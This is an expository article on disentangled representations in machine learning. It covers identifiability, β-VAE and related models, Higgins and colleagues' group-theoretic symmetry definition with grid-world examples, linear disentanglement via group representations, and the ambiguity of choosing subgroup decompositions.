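# Disentangled representations: the symmetry definition, the impossibility of learning them from unlabelled data alone, and what the benchmarks show

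## What is a disentangled representation meant to be?

In machine learning, a representation is the vector of numbers that a model computes from an observation such as an image. A disentangled representation encodes separate properties of the world in separate parts of that vector. Researchers have wanted such representations since the early 1990s, mostly because they expected them to be easier for other programs to use. Two recurring questions are what exactly "disentangled" means and whether a model can learn a disentangled representation from unlabelled data.

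Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, give the example of a small world in which a single object sits on a grid. The object can step up, down, left or right, and if it steps off one edge, it reappears at the opposite one. It can also change colour in steps around a colour wheel. A model receives only pictures of this world, not the object's position or colour as separate values.

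Suppose the object is in column 2, row 5, and has colour number 1. One model encodes the picture as (2, 5, 1). Another encodes it as (3, 1, 5), where the first number is column plus colour, the second is column minus colour, and the third is the row. If the object changes to colour 2 and stays where it is, the first code becomes (2, 5, 2) and the second becomes (4, 0, 5). Two numbers in the second code have changed, and both would also change if the object moved sideways. Column, row and colour are the *factors of variation* here, properties that can each change while the others stay fixed. The first code is disentangled because each number encodes one factor, while the second is *entangled* because its first two numbers both depend on column and colour.

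The second code contains the same information as the first, since half the sum of its first two numbers is the column and half their difference is the colour. Disentanglement concerns how a code arranges its information, which can differ completely between two codes with the same content. A program that sorts objects by colour can read one number of the first code and ignore the rest. With the second code, it must first learn to calculate the colour from two numbers, and in a real network that calculation would be nonlinear and involve many numbers.

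### The latent-variable picture

Most of the theory assumes that data are generated in two steps, which Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) describe in their usual form in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. The first step draws a vector $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$ of *latent variables*, which are not observed, from a probability distribution $p(z)$. The second step turns $z$ into an observation $x$. Without noise, $x = f(z)$, where $f$ is called the *mixing function*. In the grid world, $z$ holds the column, row and colour, and $f$ is the graphics program that turns these three numbers into a picture, which may have thousands of pixels.

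Learning the factors then means running $f$ backwards while knowing only $x$. Moran and Aragam (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, state what success would be. A learned code $\hat z$ is disentangled with respect to the true $z$ if

$$(\hat z_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, \hat z_{\sigma(d)}) = (g_1(z_1), \dots, g_d(z_d)),$$

where $\sigma$ reorders the coordinates and each $g_k$ is a reversible function of a single number. Every learned coordinate depends on one true factor and on no other.

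The *Jacobian* gives a way to check this. It is the matrix of partial derivatives of a function, and its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ tells how strongly output $i$ responds to input $j$. If position and colour could vary smoothly, the two codes above would have these Jacobians with respect to column, row and colour:

$$J_{\text{separate}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{mixed}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

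The matrix for a disentangled code has exactly one non-zero entry in each row and column. The mixed code fails this test for the column and colour factors, but the row factor still has its own coordinate. Locatello and colleagues use "completely entangled" only for the extreme case, in which practically every entry is non-zero everywhere.

Whether anyone can recover $z$ at all is a question of *identifiability*. A statistical model is identifiable if two different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution of data. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains the idea with a coin. A biased coin lands heads with probability $\theta$, and enough tosses reveal $\theta$, so that model is identifiable. A computer could also simulate the coin by drawing a number from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$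 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and reporting heads when the number is above zero. The chance of heads then depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 gives heads about 84% of the time, and so does a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 2. Because both settings produce the same distribution of data, no number of tosses and no estimation method can tell them apart.

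The strict definition is too demanding for latent variables, so researchers relax it. They call latent variables identifiable if the distribution of the data determines them up to reordering and up to rescaling or relabelling each one separately. Reordering and rescaling are harmless because neither makes a coordinate respond to a second factor. The factors have no natural order, so a code with colour in slot 3 is as good as one with colour in slot 1. The choice of scale is also arbitrary, like the choice between metres and feet. If a model doubles a latent variable and its mixing function responds half as strongly to it, every image stays the same.

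Khemakhem and colleagues, in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019), judged that the remaining freedom "may be inconsequential in many applications". Zheng and colleagues, in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022), call it trivial compared with the real non-uniqueness of nonlinear models, in which the factors themselves get mixed. Recent theory, such as *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026), still proves its results up to the same ambiguity. But the relabelling must be reversible, and Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that some of the simplest models recover only the square of each component. If position, measured from the centre, were such a component, an object three steps to the left would get the same code as one three steps to the right.

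If a model is not identifiable, many solutions fit the data equally well, and choosing among them requires an *inductive bias*, which is any assumption, in the model or about the data, that favours some of them over others. For example, the architecture of a convolutional network builds in the assumption that shifting a picture should shift its features without otherwise changing them.

The favourite assumption about latent variables has been *statistical independence*, which holds when the values of some variables tell nothing about the values of the others, so that $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. Colour is independent of position in the grid world if the mix of colours is the same in every square. *Total correlation* measures how far a set of variables is from this condition:

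$$TC(z) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z) \,\Big\|\, \prod_j q(z_j)\Big).$$

Here $q(z)$ is the joint distribution of the variables, and the product is the joint distribution they would have if they were independent. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero only when the two are the same.

Coordinates can be independent without being disentangled. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) warned in *β-VAE* that classical methods can produce independent components that do not line up with the factors behind the data. For example, if two independent Gaussian variables have equal variance, rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives new coordinates that are also independent, but each mixes both of the original variables.

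### Variational autoencoders and β-VAE

Most attempts to learn disentangled representations start from the *variational autoencoder* (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). A VAE has two neural networks, an *encoder* and a *decoder*. The encoder takes an image $x$ and returns a mean and a variance for each latent variable. These define the *approximate posterior* $q(z|x)$, an estimate of the latent values that could have produced $x$. The decoder takes a sample $z$ from this distribution and is trained to reconstruct the image, and so defines $p(x|z)$. The model also assumes a *prior* $p(z)$, the distribution of the latent variables before an image is observed, which is usually a set of independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. After training, researchers usually take the encoder's mean as the representation and ignore the variance.

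Higgins and colleagues added a single number, $\beta$, to the VAE's objective. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x) \,\|\, p(z)\big),$$

averaged over the images. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second charges the encoder for every departure from the prior. An encoder that matched the prior exactly would return the same distribution for every image, and the code would carry no information, so the charge works as a price on information. With $\beta = 1$ this is the ordinary VAE. With $\beta > 1$ the price goes up, and a latent variable has to improve the reconstruction by more to be worth using.

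The average of the second term splits into two parts, which makes it easier to see what β does:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z|x) \,\|\, p(z))\big] = I(x;z) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z) \,\|\, p(z)).$$

The first part is the mutual information between image and code, which measures how much one can learn about the image from its code. The second measures how far $q(z)$, the distribution of codes over the whole dataset, is from the independent prior. Raising β therefore both reduces the information and pushes the coordinates towards independence. According to Locatello and colleagues, Kim and Mnih objected in 2018 that reducing the information is neither necessary nor desirable. Their FactorVAE keeps the ordinary VAE objective and adds a penalty on total correlation alone.

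Higgins and colleagues offered a hypothesis, but no derivation, for why this method should disentangle the factors. They reasoned that if independent factors generated the images, then limiting the information in the code and pushing its dimensions towards independence should make a code along those factors the most efficient one. The right β varied widely between datasets. They used 5 for images of chairs, 20 for 3D faces and 250 for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. A high β also loses fine detail in the reconstructions, so how well a model fits the data is a poor guide to how well it disentangles.

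### From factorial codes to β-VAE

The goal predates the term "disentangled". In *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, Schmidhuber (1992) wanted a reversible code whose symbols are statistically independent, an aim he credited to Barlow and colleagues (1989). Such a code is "factorial" because the probability of an input is the product of the probabilities of its symbols. His method gave each unit of the code a small network that learned to predict the unit's value from all the others, while the units were trained to make those predictions fail. His example resembles the grid world. In images of objects that move independently, neighbouring pixels of one object vary together, so a factorial code cannot store them in separate units, but it could use a symbol for each object's position. He described his own experiments as toy experiments.

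Higgins and colleagues trace this use of the term "disentangling" to work by Yoshua Bengio in 2009. Desjardins, Courville and Bengio later used it in the title of *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (2012), which gives the example of faces, where a person's identity and expression both affect the image. Computer vision researchers commonly designed *invariant* features, which ignore whatever does not matter for the task. But features that ignore identity in order to read expressions cannot be used to recognise people.

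In their review *Representation Learning* (2012; journal version 2013), Bengio, Courville and Vincent turned this into general advice to disentangle as many factors as possible while discarding as little information as is practical. Their notion of disentanglement was informal. They expected factors to change independently of one another, with only a few changing from one moment to the next, but wrote that how to turn the goal into a training criterion "remains clearly open".

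Two methods then seemed to learn disentangled representations of realistic images without labels. In *InfoGAN*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016) used a generative adversarial network, in which a generator turns random noise into images and a second network learns to tell them from real ones. They set aside a few of the noise inputs as a code and rewarded the generator when another network could recover the code from the image. On handwritten digits, a ten-valued code matched the digit shown with 5% error, and two continuous codes controlled the digit's rotation and width. On CelebA, the later β-VAE separated the direction of a face from emotion and hair style, whereas the ordinary VAE mixed direction with emotion, glasses and gender.

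These results were striking, but they depended partly on human choices and judgement. Chen and colleagues picked a ten-valued code for a dataset with ten digits. Higgins and colleagues had to choose β either with a score that requires known factors or by looking at the images. Much of the evidence consisted of rows of images in which one latent variable changes and a viewer names what changed.

### The hopes, and what was missing by 2018

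Bengio wrote in *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) that if researchers could separate the underlying factors, they "would have almost solved the learning problem". He reasoned that a new task usually depends on only a few factors, so if each factor has its own coordinate, the learner can focus on the relevant ones and should need fewer labelled examples. Higgins and colleagues also hoped that such a representation would transfer to new combinations. A model trained on small green apples and big red ones might handle a big green one, because it already represents size and colour separately. People also expected to be able to interpret the representation by changing one coordinate and seeing what happens.

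Even then, Chen and colleagues cautioned that a disentangled code helps only with natural tasks, and would be no use for deciding whether an image has an even number of red pixels. Moran and Aragam add that the data can fully determine a coordinate that corresponds to nothing a person would find meaningful. Locatello and colleagues later tested whether disentanglement makes it possible to learn from fewer examples, and could not confirm that it does.

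By 2018 researchers still had no agreed definition of a disentangled representation. They disagreed about what counts as a factor, whether a factor may occupy several coordinates, and whether the axes of the code have to be unique. Some had used "disentangled" to mean little more than "independent". Higgins and colleagues proposed a definition based on transformations that change one aspect of the world and leave the rest unchanged.

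The field also lacked any proof that the methods could work. Hyvärinen and colleagues observe that for most models in unsupervised deep learning, including VAEs and adversarial networks, nobody had shown that training recovers the original latent variables. Good images were weak evidence of a good representation because, as Chen and colleagues had noted, it is easy to construct a perfect generative model with an arbitrarily bad representation. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019), which first circulated in late 2018, then proved that no unsupervised method can succeed in general without inductive biases on both the models and the data.

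## How does the group-theoretic definition work?

Higgins and colleagues define disentanglement by how a code changes when the world changes. In the grid world, moving the object one step to the right changes its column but not its row or colour. Roughly, a code for that world is disentangled if horizontal steps, vertical steps and colour changes each affect only their own separate part of the code. The formal definition uses group theory to make "part" and "change" precise.

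### Why start from transformations?

Before 2018, most researchers described disentanglement in terms of "generative factors", the quantities used to make the data. For a synthetic dataset, these are the inputs to the graphics program, so they depend on how the programmer chose to specify each property. Colour can be a single hue or amounts of red, green and blue, and position can be a column and row or a distance and an angle. Photographs have no such list of inputs. Higgins and colleagues considered generative factors ill-defined and replaced them with transformations that change some properties of the world and preserve others, which they call *symmetries*. For example, repainting an object without moving it changes its colour and preserves its position, whichever numbers describe them.

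The idea comes from physics. Emmy Noether proved that every conservation law comes from a continuous symmetry. Energy is conserved because the laws of physics are the same at all times, and momentum because they are the same in all places. Physicists then shifted their attention from objects to transformations, which led to new predictions. In 1962 Murray Gell-Mann used a classification of particles by their symmetries to predict the omega minus, which experimenters found two years later. Higgins, Racanière and Rezende (2022), in *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence*, add that the tasks people care about mostly concern physical objects, so a representation that reflects physical symmetries should suit those tasks.

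The analogy with physics motivates the definition but doesn't prove that it is the right one. The grid world uses the word "symmetry" more loosely than Noether's theorem, where a symmetry preserves the quantity from which the laws of motion follow. In the grid world, it is a move that changes an object's position or colour but preserves its identity. The success of symmetry in physics also doesn't show that a learner does better with a code built around symmetries.

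### Groups and actions

Suppose the grid world has four columns, four rows and four colours, each numbered from 0 to 3. It then has $4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$ states, written $(x, y, c)$. Let $e$ be doing nothing and $r$ be one step to the right. Two steps are $r^2$, three are $r^3$, and four bring the object back to where it started, so $r^4 = e$. The horizontal moves are therefore $\{e, r, r^2, r^3\}$, and $r^3$ has the same effect as one step to the left.

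These moves form a *group*, which is a set with a rule for composing any two elements into another element of the set. Composition must be associative, so that $(g \circ h) \circ k = g \circ (h \circ k)$. The set must also contain an identity element that changes nothing, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. This group is $C_4$, the cyclic group of order 4. Composing two of its elements means adding their numbers of steps and dropping any multiple of four, so $r^3 \circ r^2 = r$.

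Every transformation in a group must have an inverse, which excludes many ordinary events. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat, 2019) gives the example of an agent that eats an item it has collected. If nothing the agent can do brings the item back, eating it doesn't belong to any symmetry group of that world.

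A group is abstract, and the same one can transform many kinds of things. The quarter turns of a photograph also form $C_4$, and so do steps around a wheel of four colours. A *group action* is what connects a group to the things it transforms. An action of $G$ on a set $X$ gives, for every $g$ in $G$ and $x$ in $X$, a new element $g \cdot x$, and it follows two rules:

$$e \cdot x = x, \qquad g \cdot (h \cdot x) = (g \circ h) \cdot x.$$

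For a step to the right, $r \cdot (x, y, c) = (x + 1 \bmod 4,\ y,\ c)$. The definition of disentanglement requires the same group to act on two sets, the states of the world and the codes.

### Direct products and equivariant maps

A general move in the grid world consists of some steps right, some steps up and some steps around the colour wheel. One can write it as a triple such as $(1, 0, 2)$, and compose two moves by adding the triples entry by entry, again dropping multiples of four. This makes the whole group a *direct product*,

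$$G = G_x \times G_y \times G_c,$$

where each subgroup is a copy of $C_4$. Because each entry has its own arithmetic, a horizontal step and a colour change *commute*, meaning that their order makes no difference.

The subgroups of a direct product must commute with one another, but the elements within one subgroup need not. Higgins, Racanière and Rezende illustrate this with three tables that each hold a cube and a pyramid. There are six ways to rearrange the cubes, and the result of two rearrangements can depend on which comes first. But it never matters whether someone rearranges the cubes or the pyramids first. The group of all rearrangements is therefore a direct product of two groups with six elements each.

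Their counterexample is the group of eight rotations and reflections that map a square picture onto itself. One subgroup contains the four rotations by multiples of 90 degrees, and another contains a fixed reflection and the identity. Each of the eight can be made in exactly one way by applying an element of the first subgroup and then an element of the second. The group is still not the direct product of these subgroups, because turning the picture by 90 degrees and then reflecting it gives a different result from reflecting it and then turning it.

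The last ingredient is the *equivariant map*. If $G$ acts on both $W$ and $Z$, then a map $f$ from $W$ to $Z$ is equivariant when

$$f(g \cdot w) = g \cdot f(w) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in } G \text{ and } w \text{ in } W.$$

If an encoder $f$ is equivariant, changing the world and then encoding it gives the same code as encoding the original state and then applying the corresponding change to the code. An *invariant* map instead satisfies $f(g \cdot w) = f(w)$. For example, a classifier discards a teapot's orientation if it outputs "teapot" whichever way up the teapot is. In a disentangled code, the whole code is equivariant, and each part is invariant to every subgroup except its own.

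### The three conditions

Higgins and colleagues describe a model of the world with three sets and two maps. $W$ contains the states of the world, $O$ the observations and $Z$ the codes. The map $b$ turns a state into an observation, and $h$ turns an observation into a code:

$$W \xrightarrow{\ b\ } O \xrightarrow{\ h\ } Z, \qquad f = h \circ b.$$

In the grid world, $b$ is the graphics program and $h$ is the encoder. The composite map $f$ leads directly from $(x, y, c)$ to a code. Suppose that a group $G = G_1 \times \dots \times G_n$ acts on $W$. The code is disentangled with respect to this decomposition of $G$ if:

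1. there is an action of $G$ on $Z$;
2. $f$ is equivariant between the actions on $W$ and $Z$;
3. $Z$ splits into parts, $Z = Z_1 \oplus \dots \oplus Z_n$, such that $G_i$ changes only $Z_i$ and all the other subgroups leave $Z_i$ fixed.

With two subgroups, the splitting condition takes the form

$$(g_1, g_2) \cdot (z_1, z_2) = (g_1 \cdot z_1,\ g_2 \cdot z_2).$$

Any encoder $f$ that gives each state a different code can satisfy the conditions about the action and equivariance, even if it assigns codes to the 64 states arbitrarily. One can define an action on the codes by decoding, moving the object and encoding again, so that $g \cdot z = f(g \cdot f^{-1}(z))$, and equivariance follows from this definition.

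The definition cannot be met if $f$ gives two states the same code but gives them different codes after the same action. Suppose a screen hides one column of the grid. A red object and a blue one behind the screen produce the same picture and therefore the same code. After a step to the right, they look different and get different codes, but a rule that starts from the shared code can produce only one of them. Higgins and colleagues reply that an observer who can move around and look behind things can often remove such ambiguities.

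The splitting condition is therefore the main restriction in the definition, and how strict it is depends on what counts as a part. The parts are normally linear subspaces of a vector space. If any division of $Z$ were allowed, the 64 arbitrary codes would satisfy the condition, because each could be relabelled with the column, row and colour it stands for.

The subspaces don't have to lie along the coordinate axes. The code from the start, for example, consists of column plus colour, column minus colour, and row. A horizontal step moves this code along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$, a colour change moves it along $(1, -1, 0)$, and a vertical step moves it along $(0, 0, 1)$. These directions span three separate subspaces, so the code meets all three conditions, but it fails the Jacobian test, which requires each coordinate to depend on one factor. Under the symmetry definition, a reversible linear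 mixture of a disentangled code is still disentangled. Only nonlinear mixing, or mixing within the group itself, can make a code fail the definition.

The definition refers to $W$, which is unobserved, so Tonnaer, Pérez Rey and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement*, let $G$ act directly on the observations. This gives the same definition if no two states look alike and exactly one group element leads from any state to any other. The grid world meets both requirements, with 64 moves for its 64 states. But this approach still requires knowing how $G$ acts. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) calls the definition convincing and principled, but points out that unsupervised methods cannot obtain the true factors and so often rely on conditions that are necessary for meeting the definition. Higgins and colleagues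 also assume that a useful decomposition of $G$ is given, and leave open how to choose one.

### The linear version

The plain code $(x, y, c)$ satisfies the definition, but a step to the right adds 1 to the first number unless that number is 3, when it subtracts 3. Higgins and colleagues also propose a stricter version, in which each subgroup acts on its subspace by matrix multiplication. Tonnaer and colleagues call this *linear symmetry-based disentanglement*, or LSBD. One matrix then predicts the effect of a move from every state, including those at the edge. Higgins and colleagues expected an agent to learn such a model of its world much more efficiently than a model with nonlinear rules.

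Their example places the values of each factor around a circle:

$$f(x, y, c) = (\omega^x,\ \omega^y,\ \omega^c), \qquad \text{where } \omega = e^{2\pi i/N}.$$

With $N = 4$, $\omega$ equals $i$ and the code is $(i^x, i^y, i^c)$, so the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 correspond to the complex numbers $1$, $i$, $-1$ and $-i$. The state $(1, 2, 3)$ has the code $(i, -1, -i)$. A step to the right changes the state to $(2, 2, 3)$, which has the code $(-1, -1, -i)$. Multiplying the first entry of the old code by $i$ gives the same result, because $i \cdot i = -1$. Another step turns $-1$ into $-i$, and one more turns $-i$ into $1$, the code for column 0, so multiplying by $i$ also works when the object crosses the edge.

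A neural network usually works with real numbers, so one can store each complex number $a + bi$ as the pair $(a, b)$. Multiplying by $i$ then becomes a quarter turn of the plane, which has the matrix

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The code now has six real entries, and a step to the right from $(1, 2, 3)$ looks like this:

$$\begin{pmatrix} R & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & I \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \\ -1 \\ 0 \\ 0 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 0 \\ -1 \\ 0 \\ 0 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

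Here $I$ is the $2 \times 2$ identity matrix, which changes nothing. The matrix for a step up has $R$ in the middle block instead, and the matrix for a colour change has it in the last. With $N$ columns, the block for a horizontal step rotates its plane by $360/N$ degrees.

One real number per factor would not be enough. A step to the right would multiply that number by some constant $a$, and because four steps change nothing, $a^4$ would have to be 1. The only real solutions are 1 and $-1$, so the number could take at most two values across the four columns. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues made this argument for a world with position alone, and concluded that two cyclic coordinates need four real dimensions. This is true if the code must distinguish all the positions, but they state the theorem for every code that isn't constant, which is slightly too strong. If the number of columns is even,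 a step can act linearly on a single entry by switching it between 1 and $-1$, although that entry records only whether the column is odd or even.

#### The link to irreducible representations

In algebra, "representation" has a second meaning. A *group representation* $\rho$ assigns an invertible matrix $\rho(g)$ to every group element in such a way that composing elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices:

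$$\rho(g \circ h) = \rho(g)\,\rho(h).$$

A representation is *irreducible* if its space contains no smaller subspace, apart from zero, that all the matrices map into itself. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) states the standard result that, after a suitable change of basis, any finite-dimensional representation of a compact group consists of irreducible ones arranged as blocks along the diagonal. Compact groups include all finite groups and the groups of rotations. In *Homomorphism Autoencoder* (2022), linear disentanglement also takes a block form, with one block for each subgroup.

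For $C_4$ and complex numbers, there are four irreducible representations, one for each $k$ from 0 to 3. In each of them, one step multiplies a single complex number by $i^k$. With $k = 0$ nothing happens, and mathematicians call that representation trivial. An irreducible representation of the full grid-world group combines one choice of $k$ for each subgroup, a combination known as a tensor product. A move of $a$ steps right, $b$ steps up and $d$ colour steps then multiplies the number by

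$$i^{\,k_x a + k_y b + k_c d}.$$

There are 64 such combinations. A linear disentangled code may use only those where at most one of $k_x$, $k_y$ and $k_c$ is nonzero, because otherwise two subgroups would change the same number. Ten qualify: the trivial one and three for each subgroup.

The code $e^{2\pi i(x+y)/N}$ is excluded because it has $k_x = k_y = 1$. With $N = 4$, the position $(1, 2)$ has the code $i^3 = -i$, and a step right or a step up changes it to 1. Many positions share the same code, but adding a second entry, to give $(i^{x+y}, i^y)$, makes all 16 codes different. Every move acts on this code by a matrix. However, a step up changes both entries, and no change of basis can prevent this. A code can therefore be equivariant, linear and complete but still entangled.

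Whether a code counts as disentangled depends on how the group is decomposed, here into horizontal and vertical steps. If we instead split the same group into steps right and diagonal steps up and to the left, each kind of step would change only one entry of $(i^{x+y}, i^y)$, and this code would count as disentangled.

### Why rotations in three dimensions stay together

Under the symmetry definition, a disentangled code cannot store an object's orientation as three separate angles, one for each axis, although people often describe orientation that way. This is because the same two rotations about different axes can produce different orientations, depending on their order. For example, suppose a dot is on top of a ball, at the point $(0, 0, 1)$. A 90-degree rotation about the $x$ axis moves the dot to $(0, -1, 0)$, and a 90-degree rotation about the $y$ axis then leaves it there. In the opposite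 order, the rotation about the $y$ axis moves the dot to $(1, 0, 0)$, and the rotation about the $x$ axis leaves it there.

Suppose only rotations about $x$ could change one part of a code, and only rotations about $y$ could change another. The order of the two rotations would not affect this code, because each would change only its own part. By equivariance, both final orientations would then have the same code. The parts could therefore be separate only if different orientations shared a code.

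Rotations about each axis form a subgroup of $SO(3)$, the group of all rotations in three dimensions. Any two of these subgroups share only the identity, and together the three generate every rotation. But the subgroups don't commute with each other, so $SO(3)$ is not their direct product. *Learning Disentangled Representations and Group Structure of Dynamical Environments* (Quessard, Barrett and Clements, 2020) points out that $SO(3)$ is not a direct product of any smaller groups. Orientation is therefore a single factor that needs several dimensions.

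Colour can be separated from rotation, because repainting an object and then turning it gives the same result as turning it and then repainting it. The full group is $SO(3) \times G_c$, where $G_c$ is the group of colour changes, and a code can give each factor its own subspace. Quessard and colleagues obtained such a code in an experiment with pictures of a teapot. Six actions turned the scene by 72 degrees in either direction about one of three axes, and two others cycled through five background colours. The model had five latent dimensions and learned from recorded sequences of actions. After training, the rotations acted on three of the dimensions and the colour changes on the other two.

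Each rotation has its own 3×3 matrix, but a single code vector of three numbers can't identify every orientation. Turning an arrow about its own length leaves it unchanged, so if the code is exactly equivariant, two orientations that differ by such a turn must share a code. Adding a second arrow along a different line, for six numbers in total, removes the ambiguity.

### What CCI-VAE learned in the grid world

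Higgins and colleagues did not propose a method for learning codes that satisfy their definition. They did compare it with what an existing model learns, and chose CCI-VAE, a variant of β-VAE that Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*. In β-VAE, each departure from the prior has a fixed price. CCI-VAE has a target $C$ for the size of the departure, which grows during training, and maximises

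$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \gamma\,\big|D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) - C\big|.$$

The code can therefore carry little information at first and more later on.

Higgins and colleagues trained the model on still images of the grid world, with shades of grey in place of colours. The code it learned was approximately

$$f(x, y, c) \approx (\lambda_x x,\ \lambda_y y,\ \lambda_c c),$$

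where each $\lambda$ is a constant. Column, row and shade each had a coordinate of their own, and moving right and then up led to the same code as moving up and then right. Higgins and colleagues considered this an acceptable approximation to a disentangled code. They reached that judgement by looking at decoded images and at plots of the codes, and reported no score.

This code doesn't capture the wrap-around. With four columns, the first coordinate takes the values $0$, $\lambda_x$, $2\lambda_x$ and $3\lambda_x$. Columns 0 and 3 are neighbours in the world, but their values are the furthest apart. The code also isn't linear in the required sense. Away from the edge, a step right adds $\lambda_x$ to the first coordinate, and no matrix can do that, because a matrix maps zero to zero.

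The general definition can allow both defects because it accepts any rule for changing the codes, including one with an exception at the edge. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues trained a variant of CCI-VAE on a world where only position varies, then trained a separate network to predict how each action changes the code, including the jump at the edge. They counted the result as disentangled in the general sense. CCI-VAE does not meet the linear version of the definition, even with extra latent dimensions. When given four, it encoded position in two and left the other two unused.

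Quessard and colleagues got the same flat grid from CCI-VAE in four dimensions. They concluded that the grid reflects the structure of the images rather than the dynamics of the world. A still image doesn't show that an object at the right edge is one step from the left edge. Higgins, Racanière and Rezende acknowledge that disentangling VAEs commonly lose the cycle. Tonnaer and colleagues later tested six VAE-based methods on several datasets with cyclic factors, and none scored well on their measure of linear disentanglement.

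### Modularity, compactness and explicitness

Higgins and colleagues also compared their definition with three properties that earlier researchers had disagreed about, using terms from Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss*. A code is *modular* if each coordinate encodes at most one factor, *compact* if each factor is encoded in only one coordinate, and *explicit* if a linear transformation of the code recovers the values of all the factors. A method can improve one property while worsening another. When Ridgeway and Mozer raised β in a β-VAE trained on pictures of video-game characters, modularity improved but explicitness got worse.

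Four codes of the grid world with $N = 4$ show how the properties relate to the definition. Each complex entry counts as two real coordinates.

| Code | Modular | Compact | Column number is a linear function of the code | Disentangled | Linearly disentangled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(x,\ y,\ c)$ | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| $(x+c,\ x-c,\ y)$ | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| $(i^x,\ i^y,\ i^c)$ | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
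| $(i^{x+y},\ i^y,\ i^c)$ | no | no | no | no | no |

Everyone agreed on modularity, and Higgins and colleagues wrote that their definition preserves it when subgroups replace factors. This is true of subspaces but not always of coordinates, as the second code in the table shows. They also accepted that their definition conflicts with common intuition about three-dimensional rotations, because the factors people would name cannot be separated.

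Compactness was more contentious, with most recent methods and metrics assuming that a factor should occupy one coordinate and other researchers accepting several. Under the symmetry definition, a factor can have any number of dimensions, and any basis for its subspace is acceptable. Colour could be represented as a single hue or as a mixture of red, green and blue. If all changes of position form one subgroup, then position is one factor with two dimensions, and rotating its axes doesn't affect whether the representation is disentangled.

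Explicitness combines two demands. One is that the code should contain information about every factor. Higgins and colleagues agreed, but said that the chosen decomposition determines what the factors are. Their three conditions don't guarantee that the code contains this information, however. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues proved that a constant code, which is the same for every state, satisfies even the linear version of the definition for every decomposition. The version that Quessard and colleagues use also requires each subgroup to act non-trivially on its own subspace. A code of all zeros still passes, because every matrix maps zero to zero. To exclude such cases, the definition must also require that different states get different codes.

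The other demand is that a linear transformation should be enough to read out the factors. The general definition doesn't require this. Higgins and colleagues connected the demand with their linear version, but a linear action doesn't guarantee a linear readout. In the code $(i^x, i^y, i^c)$, columns 0 and 2 lie at opposite points of a circle, as do columns 1 and 3, so both pairs have the circle's centre as their midpoint. At the centre, a linear readout, even with a constant added, would have to equal both 1, the average of 0 and 2, and 2, the average of 1 and 3, so no linear function recovers the column number. A linear classifier can still identify each column, because a straight line can separate any one of the four points from the other three.

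## What does the symmetry definition leave undecided, and what are the rival definitions?

The symmetry definition applies only once someone has chosen how to split the symmetry group into subgroups, and even the small grid world has many possible splits. Other researchers have extended the definition or replaced it, and the alternatives differ on whether some very simple codes are disentangled.

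### One group, many decompositions

Suppose only the object's column $x$ and colour $c$ can change, each through a cycle of $N$ values. A move can then be written as $(a, b)$, for $a$ steps right and $b$ steps around the colour wheel. In the obvious decomposition, one subgroup contains the repetitions of $(1, 0)$, a step right, and the other contains the repetitions of $(0, 1)$, a colour change.

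Now replace $(1, 0)$ with $(1, 1)$, which moves the object and repaints it at the same time. Every move is still a combination of the two basic moves in exactly one way:

$$(a, b) = a\,(1, 1) + (b - a)\,(0, 1) \pmod N.$$

The repetitions of $(1, 1)$ and those of $(0, 1)$ therefore give another direct product decomposition of the same group. The matching code is $(x,\ c - x \bmod N)$. The move $(1, 1)$ raises $x$ and $c$ together, so it changes only the first entry, while $(0, 1)$ changes only the second. This code counts as disentangled, although its second entry mixes colour and position.

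With $N = 4$, an object in column 1 with colour 3 has the code $(1, 2)$. An ordinary step right changes both entries, giving $(2, 1)$, so the code is entangled under the obvious decomposition. The wrap-around makes the code jump at the edges, so it is not a linear mixture of $x$ and $c$, and a different choice of subspaces would not separate them. The linear version of the definition has the same ambiguity, since $(i^x, i^{c-x})$ satisfies it under the new decomposition.

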